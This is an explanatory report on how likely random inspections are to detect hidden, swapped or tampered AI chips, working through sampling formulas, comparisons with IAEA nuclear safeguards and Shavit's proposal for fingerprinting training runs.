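# How likely inspections are to find hidden or altered AI chips

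## What inspectors look for and how a detection probability is calculated

AI chips are the specialised data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run AI models. People who want enforceable rules on large-scale AI work often focus on these chips because they are physical objects, expensive and made in a handful of factories. Some proposals rely on hardware-embedded controls, which are functions in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that runs the device) or its housing that report or limit how somebody uses the chip. Such a control might report the chip's location or refuse to run certain jobs. It is useful only if someone would notice when the owner hides, swaps or tampers with the chip.

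Nuclear inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that a data centre holds no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a prohibited one. This is much of the appeal of controls inside the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) credits them with the most direct view of code and data, which other methods have to infer from outside, but describes their security problems as severe and unsolved. One reason is that the users themselves may want to defeat the control, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes, and they have the chip in their own building.

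Legislators are close to relying on such mechanisms. In June, the US House of Representatives (2026) published an amendment text for the Chip Security Act that would require exported AI chips to carry a "chip security mechanism" able to show whether they have been diverted. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had cleared the Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed.

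### Four kinds of violation

An inspection starts from a declared inventory, which lists the items the inspector knows about and can sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a hypothetical agreement under which states report the location and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip to an international body. An inspector working from such a list may face four kinds of violation.

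- **A missing chip** is on the list but not in the building. Baker's inspectors would pick identifiers at random, ask the operator for access to those chips and check that they are there. An operator could always answer that a chip left last week, so Baker suggests a minimum period for which a site must hold each chip before shipping it on.
- **A substituted chip** is a different device that sits in the right slot under a borrowed identity. A copied label may be enough if the inspector only reads labels. A stronger check asks the chip to prove its identity with a device key, a secret cryptographic key that it holds inside (signed reports of this kind are called attestation). Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard protection of that key as the main security issue for chips that report their own location, because anyone who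 extracts it can fake the report.
- **An altered chip** is the right chip in the right place, with its control disabled or changed. Baker's scheme again has inspectors draw a random sample and then verify that nobody has tampered with it. Everything hangs on the word "verify".
- **An undeclared chip** is in use somewhere but not on the list. Sampling from the list can never reach it. Baker therefore proposes a separate kind of visit, in which inspectors count the chips in server rooms, look into rooms that supposedly hold none, compare the building with its plans, and watch the exits in case staff carry hardware from one room to the next ahead of them.

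Nobody can say with confidence how large the undeclared category would be. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an effort by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch attributed 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller known firms and unknown owners. Chips missing from public records are not necessarily hidden, and a treaty that required owners to declare their chips would probably close much of the gap. Still, the gap means that an inspector cannot assume a list of chips is complete.

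### The chance of drawing at least one

Suppose a data centre declares an inventory of 10,000 chips, and the operator has altered 100 of them. An inspector picks 230 chips at random from the inventory and checks them. Coverage, the share of the declared inventory that the inspector checks, is 2.3%.

Suppose for now that the inspector recognises an altered chip whenever one is on the bench. The first draw misses if it lands on one of the 9,900 sound chips, which happens with probability 9,900/10,000. After a miss there are 9,999 chips left, 9,899 of them sound, so the next draw misses with probability 9,899/9,999. Multiplying 230 such fractions gives the chance that the whole sample contains no altered chip. With N for the chips on the list, d for those in violation, n for those in the sample, and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, the chance of drawing at least one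 violation is

P = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)

This is the hypergeometric form, and it gives 90.4% for the example. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use the same expression for audits of private datasets. They add that it is strictly the probability of *selecting* a bad item, and that the reviewer must then spot the defect for it to be detected.

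A simpler version pretends that the inspector puts each chip back before drawing the next. Every draw then misses with the same probability, 1 − d/N, and the formula shrinks to

P ≈ 1 − (1 − d/N)^n

which gives 90.1%. The error is on the safe side. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on tampering with AI model files, includes the short proof: each sound item that leaves the pool makes the bad ones a larger share of what remains, so real draws do slightly better than the approximation. Food inspectors use this version too. FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities*, from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service, gives 230 samples for a 90% chance of finding a violation that affects 1% of items, 300 for 95% and 459 for 99%.

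A sample would contain nd/N altered chips on average, which is 2.3 here. When violations are a small share of the list, the chance of a miss is close to e^(−nd/N), and e^(−2.3) is about one in ten. Detection becomes more likely as this average rises, regardless of whether the increase comes from more checks or more violations.

The calculation assumes that the operator can neither predict nor repeat the draw that selects what to inspect. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version of the Act passed by a House committee in March 2026 lists "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. Operators who know the date can move incriminating hardware off-site beforehand. Rehman says she has no legal background, but her objection seems right, whatever the eventual regulations say.

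Repeated draws also lower the chance of detection. Karamuk and colleagues consider a data holder with ten bad items among 1,000 and a 10% sample. The holder escapes a single draw with probability 0.35, but that rises to 0.88 if the holder can secretly make five draws and show only the best one. In the chip example, an operator who could find excuses to call off up to four inspections that would have caught it would raise its chance of escape from 10% to about 40%. Karamuk and colleagues propose making the holder commit to the list before anyone can know the random number that picks the sample, and allowing only one draw per list.

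### Weak checks and short lists

Sensitivity, written q, is the chance that a check notices a violation when it examines an item that has one. An altered chip in the sample now escapes with probability 1 − q, and the working formula becomes

P ≈ 1 − (1 − qd/N)^n

Green's *A new web application for determining sample size in freedom-from-disease testing* gives the exact counterpart of this approximation for veterinary surveys, averaging over every number of infected animals the sample might contain. The approximation is accurate enough for the 10,000 chips. With q = 0.5, the detection probability falls from 90% to 68%. With q = 0, it is zero even if the inspector examines all 10,000 chips.

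Sensitivity differs greatly among the four violations. It should be close to 1 for a missing chip, because an empty slot is hard to mistake. For a substituted chip, it depends on how the inspector identifies the chip. For an altered chip, it could have almost any value, because the evidence ranges from a broken seal to a few changed transistors.

The formula also assumes that each altered chip gives the check an independent chance to succeed. But an operator who alters 100 chips will probably alter them all in the same way, so the check will work on all of them or none. Suppose the inspector thinks the method is equally likely to detect this kind of tampering every time or never. Average sensitivity is still 0.5, but the detection probability is half of 90%, or 45%, and more sampling cannot raise it above 50%. Green, who lets sensitivity vary instead of fixing it, makes the related point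 that sample sizes may be too small if they assume sensitivity is known exactly. For chips, this looks like the more serious worry because an adversary chooses the alteration.

If the check is perfect but the operator keeps 50 of the 100 altered chips in an unlisted room, the declared 10,000 include only the other 50. The average sample then contains 1.15 altered chips instead of 2.3, and the detection probability is again 68%, the same as with a complete list and a check that misses half the altered chips. If both problems occur, the losses multiply and the detection probability falls to about 44%.

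An operator who can hide 50 chips may well be able to hide all 100, in which case the probability of detection is zero at any sensitivity. Karamuk and colleagues state explicitly that a sample from a committed list shows the quality of what is on the list, and that somebody has to establish by other means that nothing is missing from it.

### Why the percentage sampled is a poor guide

When the share of chips in violation is constant, the chance of detection depends almost entirely on the number of chips sampled. The 2.3% coverage that gave a 90% chance of detection therefore gives a different chance at sites of other sizes. At a site with 1,000 chips, 1% of them altered, a 2.3% sample is 23 chips and has only a 21% chance of including an altered one. At a site with a million chips, again 1% altered, 230 chips still give a 90% chance, and a 2.3% sample would mean 23,000 checks for almost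 no gain.

Sample sizes for livestock testing follow the same pattern. *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US animal-health inspectorate APHIS, gives an example in which a test has a sensitivity of 86% and a vet wants to detect an infection that affects 10% of a herd. The vet needs to sample 33 animals whether the herd has 1,000 or 100,000. If the vet instead wants to detect an infection that affects ten animals, whatever the herd's size, the sample has to grow with the herd, from 59 animals out of 200 to 300 out of 1,000, roughly 30% in both cases.

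The number of chips a forbidden training run needs does not grow when the rest of the world buys more, so inspectors are often looking for a fixed number of altered chips in a growing stock. If 100 altered chips sit in a stock of 100,000, a sample of 230 has only a 21% chance of including one, and inspectors need to check about 2,300 chips to reach 90%. If the stock is a million, they need to check about 23,000.

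Baker applies this calculation to the world's AI chips. He assumes a deliberately high stock of 2.5 billion chips and a serious violation that would need between 10,000 and 100,000 of them. A 90% chance of detection then requires 580,000 checks a year if the violation involves 10,000 chips, and 58,000 if it involves 100,000. The larger sample is 0.023% of all chips. Doubling the stock doubles both sample sizes. Baker calls these back-of-the-envelope numbers, and his formula leaves out sensitivity, which is equivalent to assuming q = 1. At q = 0.5, the samples would have to be twice as large.

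These figures give some support to the argument in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough, without checking every chip, because a frontier training run needs so many chips. The argument holds for large violations involving registered chips. It gets weaker as the number of chips needed for a dangerous run falls, and it doesn't apply to chips that were never registered.

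### False alarms

A false alarm is a check that flags a compliant item. Suppose the check on each chip does this 1% of the time, which might be rather good for a difficult physical examination. If inspectors check 230 chips at a data centre with no altered chips, the probability of no false alarms is 0.99^230, or about 10%. An innocent operator therefore has about a 90% chance of being accused at least once.

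That 90% chance of at least one alarm at an innocent site equals the detection probability because both come from a 1% chance repeated 230 times. Such frequent false alarms make a single alarm nearly worthless as evidence. If 100 chips were altered and the inspector recognized every altered chip examined, 99% of inspections would produce at least one alarm, compared with 90% at an innocent site. Hearing that there had been an alarm would raise a 20% suspicion of the operator to only about 22%.

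One response is to tolerate a few alarms and accuse the operator only when the number exceeds a cut-off, which Green's method sets together with the sample size. In this case, to keep wrongful accusations below 5%, the inspector has to tolerate up to five alarms in 230 checks, which lowers the chance of catching the guilty site to about 31%. Restoring that chance to 90% takes a sample of about 1,200 chips, about five times the original.

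Examining the flagged chips again by a different method usually takes less work. An innocent site produces only two or three alarms in 230 checks, so even a slow and expensive second examination is practical. If that examination also has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent of the first's, the chance of a wrongful accusation falls to about 2%. If it confirms nine in ten of the truly altered chips, overall detection falls only from 90% to 87.5%. APHIS recommends confirmatory testing during outbreaks and likewise warns that a protocol with almost no false positives will miss more real cases. Independence matters because two examinations that are both triggered by the same harmless manufacturing quirk are not much better than one.

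### What a clean inspection proves

Imagine 1,000 data centres that look alike to the inspector, who suspects on other grounds that 200 of them, or 20%, have altered 100 chips each. With a detection probability of 90% and no false alarms, inspections expose 180 of the guilty sites. The other 20 pass, together with all 800 innocent ones. Of the 820 clean results, 20 are wrong, so the suspicion attached to any site that passes is now 2.4%. This is Bayes' rule. For a starting suspicion s and a detection probability P, the suspicion after a clean inspection is

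s(1 − P) / (1 − sP)

If the check has no sensitivity, all 1,000 sites pass and the suspicion is still 20%. The inspection has cost money and provided no information, though the pass may well reassure people. The table shows the rule applied to several versions of the example, each with 230 chips drawn from a list of 10,000 and a starting suspicion of 20%.

| What the inspector suspects | Detection probability | Suspicion after a clean result |
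|---|---|---|
| 100 altered chips, q = 1 | 90% | 2.4% |
| 100 altered chips, q = 0.5 | 68% | 7.3% |
| 100 altered chips, 50 of them undeclared, q = 1 | 68% | 7.3% |
| 100 chips altered in one way, q equally likely to be 1 or 0 | 45% | 12% |
| 10 altered chips, q = 1 | 21% | 17% |
| 100 altered chips, all undeclared or q = 0 | 0% | 20% |

The row for ten altered chips shows that a clean result always refers to a violation of a particular size. According to the documentation of epiR, a software package for epidemiologists, the usual phrase "probability of disease freedom" is a misnomer for the probability that prevalence is below a level chosen in advance. Proving freedom would take a perfect test on every member of the population. Election auditors set up the problem in the same way. *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, addresses how large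 a sample must be to establish, with a given confidence, that fewer than b objects are bad. For chips, somebody has to choose b before the inspection, and the choice should be based on an estimate of how many altered chips would matter.

The starting suspicion must also be estimated, perhaps from intelligence reports or, for exported chips, from estimates of smuggling. Governments will disagree about it. If an inspection with a 90% detection probability finds nothing, a government that started with a 5% suspicion is left with about 0.5%, while one that started with 50% is still at 9% and may reasonably ask for another visit.

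## How nuclear inspectors sample declared material

Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience with calculations of this kind. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use their civilian nuclear material for peaceful purposes. It applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Most of those states must declare all their nuclear material. The five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the US and China, instead offer a list of facilities, and the IAEA picks some of them to inspect.

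### An amount, a deadline and a probability

The IAEA has to decide how much missing material its inspectors should be able to notice. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022 edition) calls this amount a significant quantity, defined as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20%. These figures allow for losses in manufacturing. Baker reports that critics consider them two to eight times too high.

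The deadline for detecting a loss depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into metal parts for a weapon, assuming it already has the equipment. The IAEA estimates seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three weeks for pure plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary sets matching goals for inspectors, who should detect a loss of separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium within a month, of the same materials in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

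Converting plutonium metal into weapon parts takes less than a month, so a state that moved quickly could have the parts ready before the monthly check was due. Baker adds that some critics consider the inspection intervals outdated because modern plants enrich uranium much faster than older ones.

The common levels for the target probability are 20%, 50% and 90%. For the most sensitive material in declared facilities, Baker puts the target at 90–95%. The IAEA notes that these levels do not account for measurement sensitivity. It also limits false alarms, typically to 1%, and an alarm first leads to further investigation.

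### A store with 200 cans

Suppose a store declares 200 cans of plutonium oxide, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. An operator who wants 8 kg has to empty at least four of them. If inspectors check n of the N cans at random, any particular can escapes the sample with probability 1 − n/N. Treated as independent, all d of the emptied cans escape with probability (1 − n/N)^d. The IAEA sets this equal to β, the chance of missing the diversion that it is willing to accept, and solves for n:

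n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1 and n is 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)), or 87.5, which the inspectors round up to 88 cans. A 50% chance requires 32 cans, and a 20% chance requires 11.

For the 10,000 chips in the earlier example, this formula gives 228 checks, close to the 230 from the approximation used there. For the plutonium store, that approximation gives 114 cans, while the exact answer is 87. The IAEA's formula stays close to the exact answer even when the sample is nearly half the store. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that it gives at most three items too many in all cases relevant to safeguards.

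The inspectors have to check 44% of the cans, compared with about 2.3% of the chips, because so few cans are enough for a bomb. That small number also makes the result sensitive to small errors in d. If the critics are right and 4 kg is enough, the operator needs to empty only two cans, and the chance that a sample of 88 includes one of them falls from 90% to 69%.

Some cans may also contain more material than others. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA’s inspection sampling plans* examines an operator who uses this variation to empty as few items as possible. If three of the 200 cans hold 2.7 kg each, the operator needs to empty only those three. A sample of 88 cans then has an 83% chance of including at least one of them, and inspectors would need to sample 108 to bring the chance back to 90%.

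### Many crude checks and a few precise ones

Counting the cans would reveal none of this if the operator left the empty ones on the shelf. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes using dummy fuel assemblies and borrowing material from another facility during an inspection. Inspectors therefore have to measure what is inside, and their instruments differ greatly in how small a loss they can detect.

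The IAEA distinguishes three sizes of discrepancy. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing from the item; in a partial defect, a fraction of it remains; in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. Some instruments can detect only gross defects. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) describes two devices that image the faint light around irradiated fuel under water. The IAEA has approved both for confirming that spent fuel is present.

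An operator who knows the inspectors' instruments will keep the loss from each item too small for them to detect. Suppose that, in the plutonium store, a quick radiation check detects an empty can but misses one that is still half full. The operator can then take 1 kg from each of eight cans. If inspectors also use a better instrument that detects this but misses losses of up to 80 g, or 4% of a can's contents, the operator can instead take 80 g from each of 100 cans. Only careful weighing and laboratory analysis will then detect the loss.

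| How the operator removes 8 kg | Cans affected | Cans to check for a 90% chance | Simplest check that notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg from each can | 4 | 88 | Quick radiation check |
| 1 kg from each can | 8 | 51 | Better instrument |
| 80 g from each can | 100 | 5 | Laboratory analysis |

Inspectors can cover all three cases with 88 cans. Five get laboratory analysis, 46 are measured with the better instrument, and 37 get only the quick check. Any of these checks will detect an empty can, so all 88 count towards finding one. The IAEA calls this a nested plan. An operator who takes less from each can has to falsify more cans, so inspectors need only five laboratory analyses instead of 88.

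Combining the measurements also helps inspectors detect small losses. Under the IAEA's plans, inspectors compare each measurement with the declared value, and a difference above a threshold raises an alarm, according to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*. The paper also studies a test that combines the differences from all the measured items and is better at detecting bias defects. Suppose the operator takes 40 g from every can and the better instrument has a typical random error of 40 g. No single reading would look suspicious, but the average of 51 readings has a typical error of less than 6 g, so an average loss of 40 g would stand out. This works only if the errors are random, because an instrument that always reads 40 g too high would hide the loss however many cans the inspectors measured.

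### What the sampling missed in Iraq

These calculations apply only to declared material. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to its declared facilities, and Baker writes that the programme nearly succeeded. Other governments discovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

The safeguards agreements of the time formally covered all of a state's nuclear material, but the negotiators had not designed them to find secret plants. Baker collects several explanations for this from experts, most with little evidence. The negotiators may have expected intelligence agencies to find and report such plants. They may have thought that few states could build a complete secret supply chain, or that no government would let inspectors roam freely. The agreements did allow special inspections at other locations, but in practice the IAEA needed credible evidence of a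 violation before it could ask for one.

The IAEA's response led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a further agreement that each state can adopt. Besides its nuclear material, a state with a protocol has to report its uranium mines, the other buildings on its nuclear sites, research that involves no nuclear material, and factories for equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to go almost anywhere else in the country to take environmental samples, for instance by wiping a surface with a cloth and analysing the particles it picks up. The state may refuse access to a particular spot, but then has to make every reasonable effort to meet the inspectors' needs at a nearby location. According to an undated IAEA statement, 136 states have a protocol in force, over two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements.

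Environmental samples can reveal what people did in a building long after they removed the equipment. But inspectors must first know which building to visit, and Baker finds that the IAEA depends heavily on national intelligence agencies for this. He counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In three of them, tips from intelligence agencies were the main reason for the investigation. The fourth was Iraq, where the UN Security Council gave inspectors special powers after the war.

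No formula gives a detection probability for this kind of search. The IAEA instead reviews all its information on a state and may conclude that it sees no indication of undeclared material or activities. Baker reports that for 2021 the IAEA had not finished this evaluation for 60 of the 132 states that had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. If it reaches that conclusion, it can relax its sampling at some declared sites. This makes sense because stolen material is much less useful to a state that has no hidden plant to process it.

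The protocol's record is encouraging but short. According to Baker, Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while subject to the protocol, although Iran denies having such a programme. Inspectors sampled three suspected sites there and found processed uranium at all of them.

### When the risk of detection deters

Inspections can also deter violations. The IAEA considers deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" but expects more of it where inspectors are better at detection. In a simple model called the inspection game, deterrence depends on more than the target detection probability.

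Suppose a violation is worth G to a state that gets away with it. If inspectors detect it, the state loses the prize and pays a penalty L. With a detection probability P, the expected gain is (1 − P)G and the expected penalty is PL. The state does better to comply when the expected penalty is larger, which means when

P > G / (G + L)

If the penalty is five times the prize, the threshold is one in six. A 20% chance of detection is then enough to deter, because the expected penalty equals the prize while the expected gain is 80% of it. If the penalty is a twentieth of the prize, the threshold is about 95%, so even a 90% chance of detection will not deter. A government that believes its survival depends on a weapon may be in this position.

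To deter cheating, detection also has to lead to a penalty. If the penalty is still five times the prize, but other governments act on only one detection in ten and otherwise let the state keep the prize, a 90% chance of detection gives only a 9% chance of punishment. The expected penalty is then 0.45G and the expected gain 0.91G, so the state cheats. This worry is realistic because, as Baker notes, the Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies no penalties. The IAEA can cut off its assistance, ask for materials back and suspend a state's membership privileges, but he considers none of these a strong deterrent. It can also report serious cases to the Security Council, and governments then decide what to do.

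The deadline matters for the same reason. If the state finishes its weapon before anybody notices, it may keep its gain (G) even after detection. Compliance is then the better choice only if the probability of detection times the penalty (PL) is greater than G. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, no detection probability is high enough.

The inspectors cannot visit every site all the time, so they also have to choose when and where to go. If the penalty is again five times the prize and a visit catches a violation 90% of the time, deterring cheating requires at least an 18.5% chance that each site is visited while the violation can still be found. Visiting one site in five at random would just be enough. But if this works, the inspectors find nothing, and their budget starts to look wasted. If their funders then cut visits to one site in ten, cheating becomes worthwhile again. An inspectorate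 that can commit to a schedule in advance therefore has an advantage over one that must justify each year's visits by what it found the year before.

A state that has decided to cheat will also look for the route least likely to be detected. Baker knows of no state that tried to divert a significant quantity from a declared facility under comprehensive safeguards, whereas Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities. This pattern fits the model, although the record would not include undetected diversions. If this reading is right, the 90% target at declared sites probably deterred diversion there, and ambitious violators turned to secret facilities instead.

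### How far the comparison with AI chips holds

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in some respects. Much nuclear material is powder or liquid, which inspectors can only measure with some error. At a plant that processes 5 tonnes of plutonium a year, an uncertainty of 0.5% is 25 kg, or about three significant quantities, and an operator could try to hide a diversion within that margin. Inspectors can count chips exactly and identify each one by its serial number. The IAEA also tracks fuel assemblies by serial number, but it can't do this for powder or liquid.

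Chips also come from few factories, whereas uranium mines and plants are more widely spread. Baker suggests that inspectors could install instruments on chipmaking machines, check what materials the factories buy, and keep monitors at the exits. The US and the Soviet Union once posted 30 monitors outside each other's missile assembly plants for a similar purpose. A count at the factory would give inspectors a total that does not depend on what owners declare, but it would miss the millions of AI chips that left the factories before counting began.

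The lack of a physical signature is a bigger problem for these older chips. When the IAEA first inspected North Korea's declared facilities, it found that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted. Particles from uranium enrichment also reveal activities that a state has not declared. Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. If an owner moves 10,000 chips out of a building before the first inspection, inspectors can't swab the empty room to learn what the chips computed or where they went.

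Chips also lack the property that keeps the cost of nested plans low. An operator who takes less plutonium from each can has to falsify more cans, so five laboratory analyses are enough to detect the smallest losses. But altering chips more subtly doesn't require altering more of them, because a chip with a few changed transistors may be just as useful for a forbidden training run as one whose control has been crudely removed. With 100 altered chips among 10,000, inspectors who want a 90% chance of detection would need to give all 228 chips in the sample their most precise examination. Cruder checks would still be worth doing because they find missing chips at low cost, but they would not reduce the number of precise examinations.

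Setting the inspection goal would also be harder for AI chips. The IAEA lists the same significant quantities in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries, because the physics of a bomb does not change. The number of chips needed for a dangerous training run will change as chips and training methods improve, so an AI inspectorate would have to revise its significant quantity regularly, probably over the objections of owners whose chips would count for the first time. It would also need a deadline for detection, because a yearly inspection, which may be adequate for low-enriched uranium, could easily come after a three-month training run had finished.

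Baker's conclusion is "qualified optimism". He argues that most of the foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale AI training are no worse than ones nuclear inspectors have managed. His rough estimates put the direct cost of chip inspections below or near that of nuclear safeguards, for which the IAEA had a budget of about $150 million in 2022. His optimism depends on two conditions. Governments should start with a limited system that they can easily expand, as they did with nuclear safeguards, and somebody has to develop a secure and affordable way to check the chips themselves without exposing their owners' secrets.

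The nuclear record supports the first condition fairly well, since every strong verification system Baker studied grew out of a weaker one. It provides much less evidence about the second. Nuclear inspectors have never had to establish what a computer was running, and their experience can't be used to estimate how often inspectors would detect an altered chip when they examined it.

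## A proposal to catch large training runs by sampling chips

A rule could require chips to keep a trace of what they compute if they don't already. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes such a scheme for governments that want to know whether a company or another country has trained an AI model in breach of agreed rules. Chips would occasionally save fingerprints of the models they train, owners would keep records that explain the fingerprints, and inspectors would examine a random sample of the chips. The proposal includes an equation for the number of chips to examine, so readers can calculate how much that number depends on each assumption.

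### How a chip would give away a forbidden run

A model in training consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the training program keeps adjusting. A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in the run holds part of them. Under Shavit's scheme, the firmware briefly halts the chip at random moments, copies its part of the weights to the owner's storage, and computes a hash of the copy. A hash is a short code that anyone can recompute from the same data but that practically no other data will produce.

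This hash is the fingerprint, which the firmware either keeps in memory that the owner can't write to or signs and sends to a server that the inspectors trust. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the model, but the owner can later match it only by producing the original weights. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each one.

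The weights on one chip don't show how long the training lasted or what data it used. Owners also have to keep a training record of every run, with the data in the order it was used, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved during training. When inspectors find a fingerprint, the owner has to supply the matching record, which shows whether the run broke the rules. Small runs need records too, because a fingerprint alone can't distinguish them from large ones.

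For each chip in the sample, an inspector confirms the serial number, reads the fingerprints and looks for signs of tampering with the logging. The inspector can do this on site, or the owner can remove the server's storage and ship the server to a neutral place. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its signed firmware, but he argues that most such attacks damage the chip in ways a later examination would reveal. If he is right, every chip used in a forbidden run should carry either an incriminating fingerprint or signs of tampering, apart from a few that happened to save no fingerprint.

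### From the size of a run to the size of a sample

The general sampling formula needs to know how many chips are in violation. Shavit derives that number from the size of the run, using these variables:

- **H** is the size of the run that inspectors want to catch, in arithmetic operations.
- **a** is the number of operations one chip can perform in a day.
- **T** is the length of the run in days.
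- **C** is the number of chips the owner has.
- **f** is the average number of fingerprints a chip saves per day.
- **T_m** is the number of days between rounds of inspection.
- **s** is the number of chips inspectors examine in each round.
- **p** is the detection probability they want.

A run of H operations in T days needs at least H/(aT) chips, so a randomly drawn chip belongs to the run with probability H/(aTC). To provide evidence, the chip must also have saved a fingerprint. If chips save fingerprints at random times at an average rate f, a chip has at least one after T_m days with probability 1 − e^(−f·T_m). The chance that one draw produces evidence is the product of these two probabilities.

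Inspectors make s draws in each of T/T_m rounds, which is sT/T_m draws over the whole run. The chance that all of them miss is

(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m)))^(sT/T_m)

Setting this equal to 1 − p, taking logarithms and solving for s gives Shavit's Equation 1:

s = [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·T_m)))] × T_m/T

The first factor is the total number of draws needed, and T_m/T spreads them over the rounds. The result is conservative because a chip that has been in the run for several rounds is more likely to hold a fingerprint than the equation assumes.

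One row of Shavit's results concerns a hypothetical model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 operations, or about 10^25. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, which is 8.64 × 10^19 per day. The run therefore takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips for a year. If the owner has 100,000 chips, 0.314% of them are in the run. Shavit assumes one fingerprint every ten days on average and a round of inspections every 30 days, so a chip in the run has a fingerprint with probability 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Each draw finds evidence with probability 0.298%, and a 90% chance of detection takes log(0.1)/log(1 − 0.00298), or 771 samples a year. That is about 63 a month. (Shavit's caption gives a period of 30 days for T, but the figures in this row match a one-year run with 30 days between inspections.)

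If the owner has 10 million chips, inspectors need about 77,000 samples a year to catch the same run. The share sampled is 0.77% in both cases, because the number of chips in the run stays the same while the stock grows. Larger runs take far fewer samples to catch. With 10 million chips, inspectors need 58 samples a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10^28 operations, but 2.4 million to catch one the size of the training run for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, which took 3.1 × 10^23 operations.

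Changing the schedule of a training run does little to help its owner avoid detection. Using fewer chips for longer makes each sample less likely to include a chip from the run, but exposes the run to more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that these effects nearly cancel, and that stretching a run up to a hundredfold lowers the detection probability by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely. If 3,800 chips finish the run in 30 days, about 3,600 of them hold a fingerprint. If 38,000 chips finish it in three days, only about a quarter of them do, but that is a larger number of chips, 9,900.

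### How many inspectors that would take

For a worldwide system, Shavit assumed a stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Faster chips make the inspectors' job harder, because the same run needs only a third as many chips. Catching a 10^25 FLOP run would then require about 232,000 samples a year. He assumed that one inspector could examine at least 1,000 chips a year, so the system would need at most about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

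The figure of 1,000 chips per inspector per year is a guess. It means four or five chips per working day, which seems easy if the inspector only has to read a serial number and download some fingerprints. A serious search for tampering might take much longer. At one chip per working day, or about 220 a year, the same plan needs more than 1,000 inspectors. The estimate also leaves out the people who would check training records and maintain the register of chips.

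The world's stock has since passed Shavit's 10 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Li's more recent *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. A Russian news report on the same research, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), dates this growth to the year ending in the second quarter of 2026. Epoch's earlier figures imply about 12 million H100-equivalents at the start of that period, so the stock would have been about 31 million by mid-2026.

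The table applies Shavit's equation to both stocks. It keeps his other assumptions and uses 5 × 10^26 operations to represent a current frontier run. These are new calculations that neither Shavit nor Epoch AI has published.

| World stock (H100-equivalents) | Size of run | Samples a year for a 90% chance | Inspectors at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 10^25 | 153,000 | 153 |
| 20 million | 5 × 10^26 | 3,060 | 3 |
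| 31 million | 10^25 | 237,000 | 237 |
| 31 million | 5 × 10^26 | 4,740 | 5 |

On these numbers, three to five people could monitor frontier training runs for the whole world. Such a low number is a reason to doubt the assumptions, but the amount of sampling is clearly manageable. Sampling may even get easier for the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on unpublished models since early 2025. If the stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, the sample needed to catch a frontier run shrinks by a third to a half each year. But the sample needed to catch a run of 10^25 operations grows 2.6-fold a year, while better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations.

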